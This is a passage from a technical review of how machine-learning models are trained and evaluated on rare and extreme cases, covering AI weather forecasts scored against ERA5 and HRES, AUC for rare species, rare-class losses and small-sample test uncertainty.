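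Van Velthoven and colleagues re-evaluated the three deterministic AI models from the study by Zhang and colleagues, changing the reference but keeping the same forecasts and cases. The table gives root mean squared errors for forecasts two days ahead. ERA5 determines which cases count as records in every row.

| | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures, against ERA5 (°C) | 1.60 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
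| All temperatures, against the HRES analysis (°C) | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Heat records, against ERA5 (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat records, against the HRES analysis (°C) | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind records, against ERA5 (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind records, against the HRES analysis (m/s) | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For temperature, the ranking of the models depends on the reference data. All three AI models beat HRES on heat records when scored against ERA5, but HRES beats all three when scored against its own analysis. The same reversal appears for cold records and across all temperatures, so it has little to do with extremes. If the forecast errors are unrelated to the difference between the two references, the figures imply that the references differ by roughly 1°C, about the error of a good two-day forecast.

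Each reference favours the models that start from it. Zhang and colleagues note that ERA5 also gives the AI models an advantage because it draws on observations up to nine hours after the forecast's start time, compared with three hours for the HRES analysis. Their main test scored each model against its own reference, so the relevant scores in this table are 0.87 for HRES and 1.42–1.48 for the AI models. HRES also won their fairer second test, but that test used only the HRES analysis, so HRES's lead on observed temperature records rests on one of the two references.

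The finding that AI models forecast wind records less accurately than HRES is more robust. HRES had the smallest error at two, five and ten days ahead, whichever dataset was used to select the records and whichever was used for the true values. Smoothing probably explains part of this. Two days ahead, HRES forecast 4,438 wind records and the AI models forecast 1,096–1,344 each, while ERA5 contained 2,676. FuXi's total fell from 1,096 at two days to 38 at ten, as expected of a model that forecasts the mean.

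The choice of cases also matters for wind. For wind records that both GraphCast and HRES forecast, GraphCast had the smaller error when measured against ERA5 (0.90 m/s, compared with 1.11 m/s for HRES), and the two were almost equal when measured against the HRES analysis. The other AI models also had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5. The AI models' weakness on wind is therefore mainly in the records they fail to forecast.

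Ensemble scores also depend on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched the reference from ERA5 to the HRES analysis, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 did 43–61% worse than the physics-based ensemble in two-day forecasts across all temperatures. WeatherNext 2, which had extra training on the HRES analysis, did 31% better. For heat records, the three ERA5-only ensembles generally fell behind the physics-based ensemble when the threshold was the old record, but were ahead at higher thresholds.

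Wessel and colleagues found the opposite with a version of GenCast trained on ERA5 alone. It clearly beat the physics-based ensemble on the records of 2020 when scored against ERA5, but came last when scored against the HRES analysis. Their two operational models did worse against ERA5 mostly because they gave a high probability to records that appeared only in the HRES analysis, and these forecasts counted as false alarms when scored against ERA5.

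There are several ways around this problem. Wessel and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that treats disagreement between the references as random misclassification, and the AI ensembles scored better whichever dataset was assumed to be true. Biegert and colleagues used the potential CRPS, which removes any constant local offset by refitting each model's forecasts to the reference at each place. GraphCast's lead over HRES on that score mostly held when the reference changed. Thermometer readings are the most independent check, and the AI ensembles scored better against them on record heat in 2022.

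Two references can agree and still both be wrong. Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, noticed that GraphCast's six-hour forecasts for the Ethiopian Highlands were up to 5°C colder than ERA5 on about 7% of mornings in 2014–2016. GraphCast was right, and ERA5 was too warm because it had mixed in thermometer readings from a different hour of the day. The European Centre's operational analysis contains the same error, so switching between the two references would not have revealed it. The error is rare at the times of day that Van Velthoven and colleagues used, but it shows how a model can score worse because it is more accurate than its reference.

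### Does the physics-based ensemble forecast too few heat records or too many?

Wessel and colleagues report that the physics-based ensemble forecasts heat records too seldom, while Van Velthoven and colleagues report that it forecasts the most extreme ones far too often. One study gives observed records per forecast record and the other gives the inverse, so the table converts everything to forecast records per observed record. It also adds the results of Wang and colleagues.

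| | Wessel and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Van Velthoven and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Highest value of 1979–2017 for the month and hour | Highest daily maximum of 1979–2017 for the month | Two standard deviations above the 1979–2021 record |
| Reference data | HRES analysis | ERA5 | ERA5 |
| Grid spacing | 0.25° | 1.5° | 1.5° |
| Lead time | 3 days | 1–7 days | 2 days |
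| Physics-based ensemble | 0.68 | 1.09 | 8.31 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 1.03 | 0.37 | 0.68 |

The values 0.68 and 8.31 describe different events, so they do not contradict each other. Wang and colleagues used nearly the same threshold as Wessel and colleagues but scored against ERA5 on a coarser grid, and the physics-based ensemble no longer had a shortage of records. Most of the remaining gap, from 1.09 to 8.31, is probably due to the higher threshold.

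A small mismatch between a model's climate and the reference can produce errors that grow in this way. Suppose daily temperatures follow a normal distribution everywhere, and a model is half a standard deviation too warm in half of all places and half a standard deviation too cool in the rest. It has no bias on average, but the warm places produce many more false records than the cool places lose:

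| Threshold above the average | Days above it in the reference | Days above it in the forecasts | Forecast ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 3.7% | 1.6 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.32% | 2.4 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.0032% | 0.012% | 3.7 |

Van Velthoven and colleagues accept that such a mismatch may explain part of the AI models' growing lead on heat, since the thresholds come from ERA5 and most of the AI models learned ERA5's climate. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the lead still generally grew with the threshold when the observed temperatures came from the HRES analysis. That check had even fewer cases, with 21 at k = 2.

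WeatherNext 2 looks almost perfectly calibrated in one study but forecasts little more than a third of the records in another, in the same year. Calling a model "calibrated for extremes" therefore means little without specifying the threshold, the grid and the reference data.

### AUC for species with small ranges

For species maps, the choice of absences can matter as much as the reference data do for weather. The AUC compares each presence with each absence, so a test set full of places where the species obviously can't live gives a high score. If a share e of the absences is so easy that the model always ranks them below the presences, and the AUC on the remaining absences is A, then

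overall AUC = e + (1 − e) × A.

A model of an alpine plant that grows in a few valleys of one mountain range might have an AUC of 0.60 within that range, hardly better than guessing. If 900 of the 1,000 absences in the test set are lowland sites, and the model ranks them all below every presence, the overall AUC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.96. For a widespread plant with the same AUC of 0.60 on difficult sites but only 30% easy absences, the overall AUC is 0.72. The rarer plant seems much better modelled, but the predictions would be equally poor for a botanist searching the right habitat for either plant.

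This may partly explain why seldom-recorded plants had higher AUCs than often-recorded ones in the large test by Arens and colleagues, even though each species was scored only in its native countries or regions. But rarity does not always raise the AUC. *Using Historical Atlas Data to Develop High-Resolution Distribution Models of Freshwater Fishes* (Huang and Frimpong, 2015) modelled 76 fish species in four US river basins. It counted a species as absent where people had recorded other fish but never that one. Cross-validated AUC tended to be high for fish with large ranges and small local populations, and did not depend on the share of sites where a species occurred. Taking absences from sites that people had sampled for similar fish probably left fewer absences that were easy to predict.

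Precision-based scores largely ignore easy absences, because a site that the model ranks near the bottom never becomes a false alarm. Their weakness is that they are unstable when presences are few. Average precision, for example, goes down the model's ranked list of sites, notes the precision at each real presence and averages the results. With one presence and 1,000 absences, it compares with the AUC like this:

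| Rank of the one presence | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 10th | 0.991 | 0.10 |
| 100th | 0.901 | 0.01 |

If one absence moves above the presence in the ranking, the average precision can halve while the AUC hardly changes. Neither score matches what a surveyor needs. A surveyor with time to visit 20 sites would find the plant in the first three cases and miss it in the fourth, yet the AUC is above 0.9 in all four.

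Scores at a fixed cutoff have the same problem. If a test contains four presences and a model raises eight false alarms, the model's F1 is 0.15 when it finds one presence, 0.29 when it finds two and 0.40 when it finds three. One overlooked plant could therefore produce a gap of 0.11 to 0.14 between two models. Precision also falls as the share of absences grows, as with Finley's tornadoes, so it isn't comparable between a common species and a rare one.

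### What average scores cannot reveal about the tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no average score, even a proper one used with perfect reference data, can identify the correct value of certain properties of a distribution's tail. These include the highest possible outcome and the extreme value index, which describes how quickly the probability of an event falls as its size increases.

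These properties, written T, have something in common. If F₀ and F₁ are two distributions and λ is a number between 0 and 1, then

T(λF₁ + (1 − λ)F₀) = max[T(F₀), T(F₁)].

Suppose a river's highest possible level is 5 m under the distribution F₀ and 20 m under F₁. A mixture of the two has a highest possible level of 20 m for any positive weight λ on F₁. But the expected score of any answer changes in proportion to λ, so a scoring rule that ranks 5 m best under F₀ still ranks it above the correct answer, 20 m, when λ is small enough.

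Asking for the whole distribution does not solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb showed that a forecast can have a completely different tail from the truth and still come as close as one likes to the best expected score. For the CRPS, the expected cost of forecasting G when the truth is F is

∫ [F(z) − G(z)]² dz.

In the earlier example, the river stands at 1 m on 90% of days and 5 m on 10%. If we add a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of a catastrophic 20 m flood, a perfect forecaster has an expected CRPS of 38 cm. A forecaster who gets everything else right but rules out the flood has an expected CRPS only about 0.02 mm worse. That difference is far too small to detect in any realistic record, although such a flood would come about once every three years.

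Despite the proof, a proper score such as the Brier score can still show which of two models gives better probabilities of passing 40°C, if there are enough cases on both sides of the threshold. It cannot guarantee that the same model is also better at 45°C. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the theorem and concludes that proper scores are of little use for comparing two forecasters who both have the wrong kind of tail. A more direct check, which Wessel and colleagues also used, is whether observed values exceed a high threshold as often, and by as much, as the model forecasts. This still requires observed exceedances, and 28 cases from perhaps a handful of heatwaves are too few.

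## Whether training aimed at rare cases helps, and what it costs

If models fail on rare cases because ordinary training gives those cases too little weight, giving them more weight should help. Researchers have tried this with rare cell types, rare animals, heavy rain and strong winds. It often works when the model has enough examples to learn from, but it usually causes more false alarms. When there are no examples, some researchers add simulated ones.

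### Losses for rare classes

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. Five common alternatives modify this loss. In the table, n is the number of training examples in the correct class.

| Loss | Change to cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Weighted | Multiplies it by a weight proportional to 1/n |
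| Class-balanced | Multiplies it by (1 − β) ÷ (1 − βⁿ), with β just below 1, so that all very large classes get about the same weight |
| Focal | Multiplies it by (1 − p)^γ |
| LDAM (label-distribution-aware margin) | Subtracts a margin proportional to 1/n^¼ from the correct class's score before calculating p |
| Logit-adjusted | Adds the logarithm of each class's share of the data to its score in training, but not when predicting |

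Focal loss concentrates training on hard examples, whatever their class. With γ = 2, a picture of a cow counts for 1% of its usual loss if the model gives "cow" a 90% probability, and for 81% if the model gives it 10%. LDAM trains the model to score the correct class above the others by a margin that is wider for rarer classes. A class with one-sixteenth as many examples as another has a margin twice as wide.

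### Rare cell types

The most systematic comparison of these losses comes from cell biology, where classifiers identify a cell's type from its gene activity. Dong and Zhong (2026), in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, fine-tuned three pre-trained networks (scGPT, scBERT and Geneformer) on each of three datasets with each of six losses. They repeated each combination three times, for 162 runs.

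Accuracy reached 97.5%, but with cross-entropy, the networks found on average only 60–71% of the cells of each rare type (one that makes up less than 5% of the training data). The table shows recall on rare types, averaged over the networks. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to the average precision described earlier and depends only on how the networks rank the cells.

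| Loss | Multiple sclerosis, brain | Blood | Pancreas | Ranking of rare types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Weighted | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Class-balanced | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Focal | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| LDAM | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Logit-adjusted | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Class-balanced loss was the most consistent choice. Across all settings, it raised recall on rare types by 5.4 points and precision by 3.1. The choice of loss made little difference to common types, whose precision varied by only 1.1 points across the six losses and recall by 2.1. The ranking improved much less than recall, so a good part of the gain probably came from predicting rare types more readily, and less of it from telling them apart better.

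Logit adjustment also raised recall on rare types, but it had the lowest precision on them of the six losses. Leaving out the adjustment at prediction time has the same effect as dividing each class's probability by its share of the data. Suppose a cell has a 98% chance of being a type that makes up half of the data and a 2% chance of being a type that makes up one cell in 1,000. The common type scores 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96 and the rare type scores 0.02 ÷ 0.001 = 20, so the classifier picks the rare type. Among 50 such cells, it would correctly label the one rare cell and mislabel the other 49 as rare.

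### Cell types that no loss rescued

Results differed widely between rare types, which the averages don't show. Trained with cross-entropy, scBERT and Geneformer both had an F1 of zero on microglia, immune cells that play a part in multiple sclerosis. The weighted and class-balanced losses raised Geneformer's F1 to 0.84–0.87. They raised scBERT's to 0.86–0.92 in two of the three runs, but only to 0.32–0.39 in the other.

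Two other cell types in the same data scored near zero in most settings, whichever loss function was used: phagocytes, which swallow debris, and a subtype of oligodendrocytes, the cells that make the insulating myelin around nerve fibres. Each had only three training cells. Weighting three cells a thousand times more heavily makes a network fit them more closely, but it adds no information about the 82 phagocytes and 34 oligodendrocytes in the test set, which came from other patients.

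Phagocytes are also easy to confuse with other types, because the myelin they swallow leaves oligodendrocyte RNA inside them. All three networks assigned more than 90% of their misclassified phagocytes to the same two types. A random forest and a nearest-neighbour method, applied directly to the gene data, scored zero on both phagocytes and the oligodendrocyte subtype.

Dong and Zhong found four such "severely entangled" types across the three datasets. They partly blame the loss functions, because a simple classifier applied to the networks' internal description of each cell reached an F1 of 0.18–0.47 on the two brain types. But they fitted that classifier to labelled test cells, so it had about 66 phagocytes and 27 oligodendrocytes to learn from instead of three of each. The result suggests that a few dozen more examples would help, but it is weak evidence that a better loss function could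 succeed with three.

Among the other 19 rare types, changing the loss helped most for those with the fewest training cells (the correlation between the gain and the logarithm of the number of cells was −0.77). The real relationship may be weaker, because Dong and Zhong chose the loss that did best on the test data for each type. Cross-entropy was one of the options, so the gain could never be negative, and chance variation probably inflated it most for the rarest types.

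### Rare animals under new conditions

In *Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset*, Liu and Burghardt (2025) compared four loss functions on the North American camera-trap collection where more than half the pictures show cows. They also tested a scheduler, which cuts training steps to a tenth of their size whenever progress stalls. Their 2026 study extended the outside tests from one collection, ENA, to three. All the outside results in the table were obtained with the scheduler.

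| Loss | Rare species, no scheduler | Rare species, scheduler | ENA | Missouri | Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.6% | 99.2% | 48.3% | 31.9% | 62.1% |
| Focal | 96.0% | 99.2% | 49.8% | 22.5% | 63.0% |
| Weighted | 96.2% | 99.2% | 51.2% | 32.7% | 63.7% |
| LDAM | 96.2% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 35.7% | 63.8% |

On pictures from the original collection, the scheduler added 3 to 3.6 points for rare species, although it doesn't target them. The choice of loss made no visible difference there once the scheduler was in use. On ENA, whose nine species are all among the less common ones in training, adding the scheduler to training with cross-entropy loss improved the result by 10 points, and switching to LDAM loss added another 4.3.

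LDAM did not fix the worst failures. On ENA it recognised 88% of the coyotes but none of the 427 wild turkeys or 63 horses. It labelled 28 of the horses as cows and 19 as red deer. The training pictures of horses are often blurry or show only part of the animal, while the test pictures include night shots and unusual poses, so a heavier penalty for missing horses cannot teach a model what a horse looks like at night.

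The Missouri collection has many red deer and wild boar, which are common in the training data. Liu and Burghardt argue that losses aimed at rare species leave less room for common ones, so the model mislabels common animals in unusual pictures. Their evidence is mixed. Adding the scheduler to LDAM lowered accuracy on red deer from 72% to 65%, but adding it to cross-entropy also lowered overall accuracy, and LDAM beat cross-entropy with or without the scheduler. Weighted loss did clearly worse than cross-entropy only without the scheduler, scoring 24.5% against 33.5%.

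### Extra weight on extreme values

For rain, wind or river levels, training can multiply the squared error by a weight that is larger when the observed value is extreme. The river from earlier, which stands at 5 m in a flood and at 1 m otherwise, shows the effect. If errors on flood days count w times and the chance of a flood is p, the forecast with the smallest expected loss is

x = [5wp + (1 − p)] ÷ [wp + (1 − p)].

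This passes the warning level of 3 m when p is above 1 ÷ (1 + w).

| Weight on flood days | Forecast at a 10% chance of flood | Flood probability needed for a warning | False alarms per flood at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 m | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 2.0 m | 25% | 3 |
| 10 | 3.1 m | 9% | 10 |
| 100 | 4.7 m | 1% | 100 |

Every row uses the same information about the river. A larger weight only lowers the flood probability that triggers a warning, so the authorities miss fewer floods but issue more false alarms.

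*Physics-Informed CNN-LSTM for Street-Scale Urban Flood Prediction* (2026) describes an extreme case in which giving very heavy weight to wet squares of the map led the model to predict shallow water almost everywhere, because that was the easiest way to avoid missing a wet square. The model also had penalties for physically implausible flow, but these stayed close to zero and did not prevent the failure. The researchers then added penalties for false alarms.

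Smaller weights have worked better. Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, trained HRRRCast, an AI weather model for the United States, with weights that rise smoothly from 1 for ordinary rain and radar echoes to 3 for very strong ones. In tests on a coarser version of the model, these weights improved forecasts of heavy rain and strong echoes, as measured by a score that tolerates small location errors. A weight of 5 brought little further benefit for rain, and stronger weighting could make the overall distribution of forecasts less realistic. Some earlier short-range systems used weights of up to 800. In the river example, a weight of 800 would trigger a warning at a flood probability of about 0.1%.

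Even with the weighting, a single HRRRCast forecast of the strongest echoes was still slightly less accurate, point by point, than the physics-based model it learned from.

Other designs penalise false alarms within the loss. *TaiJi* (2026), which combines AI and physics-based forecasts, rewards correct predictions of heavy rain but penalises forecasting it too often or too rarely. The penalty is the squared difference between 1 and the ratio of forecast to observed heavy-rain points. Forecasting heavy rain at 300 points when it falls at 100 gives a penalty of (3 − 1)² = 4.

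Sometimes changing the warning level is enough. AIFL, a global river model trained on squared error, underestimates large floods. Its 10-year and 20-year flood levels are on average about 90% of the observed ones. *AIFL* (2026) therefore compares each forecast with the model's own flood levels. If a river's real 10-year flood is 100 cubic metres per second and the model's is 90, a forecast of 92 triggers a warning. This corrects a consistent underestimate but can't help with a flood that the model fails to predict at all.

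### Better calibration in the tail

The threshold-weighted CRPS emphasises extremes without rewarding forecasts that exaggerate them, so it can also serve as a training loss. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three-day wind forecasts at 124 British weather stations, counting winds above 12.5 m/s, roughly the strongest 2.5%, as extreme.

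They added one of two terms to the ordinary CRPS. One was the threshold-weighted CRPS, multiplied by five, so that thresholds above 12.5 m/s counted six times as much as lower ones. The other was a direct penalty for poor calibration above 12.5 m/s. The table shows how each changed the results of the simplest of their three models, compared with training on the CRPS alone.

| | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Direct calibration penalty |
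|---|---|---|
| Calibration error for extreme winds | 45% smaller | 65% smaller |
| Calibration error for all winds | 14% larger | 187% larger |
| CRPS for all winds | 0.1% worse | 4.8% worse |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.1% better | 1.2% worse |

The direct penalty improved calibration for extreme winds the most, but it made the forecasts worse even on the score that emphasizes those winds. The threshold-weighted CRPS gave a much better trade-off, though it barely improved that score.

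In theory, neither term has to make forecasts of ordinary winds worse. With enough data, a model that can represent the true probabilities minimises its loss by forecasting them, with or without the extra term. But the simplest model always forecasts a normal distribution cut off at zero, so a better fit for strong winds can mean a worse fit for ordinary ones. More flexible neural networks were also poorly calibrated for extreme winds when trained on the CRPS alone. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) examines whether tuning the weights can reduce the "body-tail trade-off" between fitting ordinary and extreme winds.

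### Letting the hottest ensemble members count more

Forecasters can also emphasise extremes after training, when they combine the members of an ensemble. Collard, Gentine and Zheng (2025), in *Power Ensemble Aggregation for Improved Extreme Event AI Prediction*, did this for extreme heat with a 50-member AI ensemble. They converted each member's temperature into a score s between 0 and 1, its percentile for that place and time of year, and combined the n scores with a power mean:

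[ (s₁^r + s₂^r + … + sₙ^r) ÷ n ]^(1/r).

When r = 1, this is the ordinary average. As r grows, it approaches the maximum, which would produce too many false alarms because one hot member out of 50 could trigger an alarm.

Suppose all ten members of an ensemble forecast Monday's temperature at the 80th percentile. For Tuesday, eight forecast the 70th percentile and two forecast the 99th. Averaging the percentiles ranks Monday as more likely to have extreme heat, at 0.80 against 0.76, although only Tuesday has members that forecast it. A power mean with r = 10 ranks Tuesday higher, at 0.85 against 0.80.

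The power mean had a higher AUC than the ensemble average at every threshold and lead time, and the improvement was larger for rarer heat. But Collard and colleagues did not compare it with the share of members above the threshold, which is the usual way to get a probability from an ensemble. That share would also have ranked Tuesday first. The power mean isn't a probability, so a forecaster would still need to choose a cutoff and count the false alarms.

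### Simulated examples

Giving rare cases extra weight doesn't help when the training data contain none, as when Sun and colleagues deleted the major hurricanes. Simulation can supply the missing examples. In *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (2019), researchers made deer artificially rare in camera-trap training data, then pasted computer-generated deer, in random poses and lighting, onto real pictures without animals.

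In work from 2019, adding artificial deer to the training images improved recognition of real deer. *Image-to-Image Translation of Synthetic Samples for Rare Classes* (2021) found that making the artificial deer look more realistic improved recognition further, at both familiar and new camera sites. *Domain Adaptation for Rare Classes Augmented with Synthetic Samples* (2021) also raised accuracy on deer, without a notable loss on other species. However, some of the empty pictures used in the 2019 work came from the test sites, so the training data included those backgrounds.

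*Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) reports that moderate amounts of artificial images helped a rare class most, while larger amounts added little or made the results slightly worse. On a medical image collection, the best result came at a fourfold ratio.

Training on simulated extremes also helps models of physical systems, at least when they are tested on simulated data. *Physics-informed reservoir characterization from bulk and extreme pressure events* (2026) added 5,000 simulated rare events to the training data for models of underground pressure. This substantially reduced errors on other simulated rare events, and it helped a model with built-in physics more than one without.

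In *Global Location-Invariant Peak Storm Surge Prediction*, Pachev, Arora and colleagues (2026) simulated over 15,000 tropical cyclones making landfall around the world and trained a network to predict the highest water level. On held-out storms, its typical error near land was 0.51 m. Training on storms from all oceans, rather than the North Indian Ocean alone, cut the error near that ocean's coasts from 0.99 m to 0.71 m. This is further evidence that models can apply what they learn about extremes in one region to another.

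The held-out storms came from the same simulator as the training data, so these errors only measure how closely the network matches the simulator, which may not match the real sea. For example, the simulator used a simplified wind formula that makes every storm symmetric, so the network could not learn any effect that asymmetric winds have on real surges.

### Errors inherited from the simulator

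*AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) measured how far such errors carry over from climate models to emulators, the neural networks that imitate them. It compared the emulators' extremes over land with ERA5. Two of the emulators imitate a climate model called SHiELD.

| | Hot extremes, June–August | Cold extremes, December–February |
|---|---|---|
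| SHiELD | 13% too large | 18% too small |
| Two emulators trained on SHiELD | 9–10% too large | 17–21% too small |
| Emulator trained on ERA5 | Within 4% | Within 4% |

Further training on better data may remove an inherited error, but it can introduce another. The emulator in *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (2026) was trained on a coarse climate model and, like that model, underestimated very heavy rain. The researchers then trained it further on a finer-grid climate model, which produces more heavy rain than observations show.

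Simulated storms more extreme than any on record are harder to check. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly altered the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until a weather model simulated it following a track like Hurricane Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data. However, their model does not resolve a hurricane's core, and they do not know how this affects the results. A network trained on these storms might learn to predict intense hurricanes with the wrong structure.

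### Which failures respond to training

Training can fix a failure when the model already ranks rare cases well but seldom predicts them. This is probably what happened with microglia, and rain and flood forecasts that are too low but in the right order have the same problem. Changing the loss function helps in such cases, and lowering the cutoff, which requires no retraining, may help too. Both changes produce more false alarms unless the ranking also improves.

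When the ranking itself is poor, the model needs new information. For horses at night or phagocytes, that means more varied examples. For rivers, it may mean a different design, such as the hybrid model's fast route for heavy rain, because changing the loss function only partly stopped the Swiss LSTM from levelling off.

Researchers can find out which problem a model has by checking how it ranks rare cases that it did not train on. With only three phagocytes in the training data, holding one back for this check would remove a third of the examples and still give almost no information about the ranking.

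## How to test a model when rare cases are few

Showing that a model is good takes many rare cases, although a few can be enough to show that it is bad. If a model fails at a rate p, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a model passes all n tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. That limit is about 10% after 30 tests and 1% after 300.

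Recall is just as uncertain. In each test below, the model found 90% of the rare animals, but its true recall could lie anywhere in the range on the right.

| Animals found | Recall compatible with the result (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 68–99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78–97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82–95% |
| 180 of 200 | 85–94% |

*Automating the Expert Eye* (2026) shows how a realistic test set can have this problem. The researchers trained a network to pick out a rare type of curve in measurements of the forces on molecules. They had 128 curves of this type and used 115 for training and tuning. They put the other 13 in a test set of 970 curves, to roughly match how rare the type is in practice. The 957 other curves are enough to measure false alarms well. But with only 13 rare curves, each miss lowers measured recall by almost 8 points, and even a network that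 found all 13 could have a true recall of only about 80%.

### Several cases from one event

These ranges assume that the cases are independent, which several pictures of a lynx from one visit to a camera are not. If n cases come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between the model's errors within a group, the cases are worth about

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

independent ones. Sixty pictures from 12 visits, with r = 0.8, are worth about 14. If the model recognises the lynx in all 60, the limit on its failure rate is therefore about 21%, and not the 5% that 60 independent pictures would give.

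Cases that are close together on a map have the same problem. The documentation for BORG, a software package that checks how researchers split their data, gives the example of 1,000 observations in an area 200 km across, where places within 50 km of each other tend to be alike. Those observations might be worth only about 100 independent ones. The 28 cases of extreme heat in the earlier comparison of AI ensembles might likewise be worth fewer than 28 independent cases.

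Testers seldom know r. A cautious approach is to assume it is 1 and count events instead of cases, so that each visit, flood or heatwave counts once.

### Test sets with extra rare cases

Testers can also collect rare cases on purpose and correct for this afterwards. Suppose half of the recordings in a test set contain a rare frog. A detector finds 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others, so its precision in the test is 98%. If the frog calls in a share π of recordings in the field, the precision there is

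recall × π ÷ [recall × π + false alarm rate × (1 − π)].

With π at one in 1,000, this comes to 4%.

The recall of 90% needs no correction as long as the extra recordings resemble those the detector will be used on. But they may not; frog calls from a sound library, for example, will probably be loud and clear. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) tested text classifiers on classes that make up about 1% of the data. It points out that random sampling cannot find enough examples of such a class to start with, and that every other way of finding them is biased. The bias mattered in some tasks but not in others. The paper recommends reporting which parts of the rare class a classifier finds, as well as its overall score.

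Another method uses the detector's own scores to decide where to look, but picks cases at random within each range of scores. *All Thresholds Barred* (2024) and *The Search for Squawk* (2025) apply it to animal sounds. The researchers run the detector on every clip, sort the clips by score and divide them into the bottom 50%, the next 25%, the next 12.5% and so on. An expert then listens to the same number of clips from each group. The share of all clips that contain the call is the sum, over the groups, of

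(share of the group's checked clips with the call) × (group's share of all clips).

In the invented example below, the detector listens for the American bullfrog, which has invaded parts of Europe. It raises an alarm on the 1% of clips with the highest scores.

| Score group | Clips | Clips checked | Checked clips with a bullfrog | Estimated clips with a bullfrog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (alarms) | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 600 |
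| Next 9% | 9,000 | 100 | 2 | 180 |
| Bottom 90% | 90,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Among the checked clips, the detector found 60 of 62 bullfrogs, a recall of 97%. After weighting, the estimate is 600 of 780, or 77%. Even this figure may be much too high. The expert found no bullfrogs in 100 clips from the bottom group, but up to 3% of that group could still contain one. That would be 2,700 missed clips and a recall of 17%. If the expert checked 3,000 clips there and again found none, the limit would fall to 90 missed clips and recall would be at least about 69%, assuming the other two estimates are exact. Most of the listening should therefore go to clips that the detector rated unlikely to contain a bullfrog.

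In simulations from *All Thresholds Barred*, the estimates improved with more checking and with a better detector, so users can improve their estimates without retraining anything. Sampling by group also makes better use of each check. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), which describes a classifier for notes on a central bank's interviews with companies, simulated a rare class and drew 60 cases from each of ten groups. The spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. The spread of the precision estimates fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

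Leaving out the weights can make a detector look better than it is. In *Living Together, Singing Together*, a study of tropical songbirds, an observer checked 50 detections in each of nine score ranges from BirdNET, a widely used classifier of bird sounds. The study then calculated precision from all 450 checked detections together, as if every range contained the same number of detections. If most detections have low scores, and low-scoring detections are more often wrong, the precision of the full set is lower than the pooled figure.

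Field studies also tend to measure precision better than recall. *Evaluation of an autonomous acoustic surveying technique for grassland bird communities* tested BirdNET on 20 species in Nebraska, using 60 detections of each species to measure precision and 50 two-minute recordings to measure recall. For a bird that sings in one recording out of ten, the recall estimate would be based on about five recordings.

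### Keeping whole regions or periods out of training

Researchers often test a model on a random tenth of their data. In a map of a forest or a species, most of these test points lie close to training points and resemble them, so a model can score well by repeating the values of nearby training points. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem for measurements close together in time, animals from one herd and closely related species. It recommends testing on whole regions, periods, herds or branches of the family tree that were held out of training.

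The difference can be large. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton, Mortier and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the mass of trees per hectare in central Africa from satellite images, climate and terrain. Their data came from inventories of 11.8 million trees.

| Test | Share of variation explained (R²) | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
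|---|---|---|
| Random tenths held out | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 regional blocks held out in turn | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the average | – | 82 |

They also removed all training data within a set distance of each test point. At 50 km the R² fell to about 0.15, and beyond 100 km it was practically zero. A model given only each place's coordinates did about as well as the full model, so the satellite and climate data probably served mainly to identify the location.

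*Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2021) argues that block hold-outs are the wrong way to measure a map's overall accuracy. If survey plots are spread evenly over a region, most unsurveyed places are near a plot, and the map is more accurate there than hundreds of kilometres away. A test that uses only distant places will therefore exaggerate the map's error.

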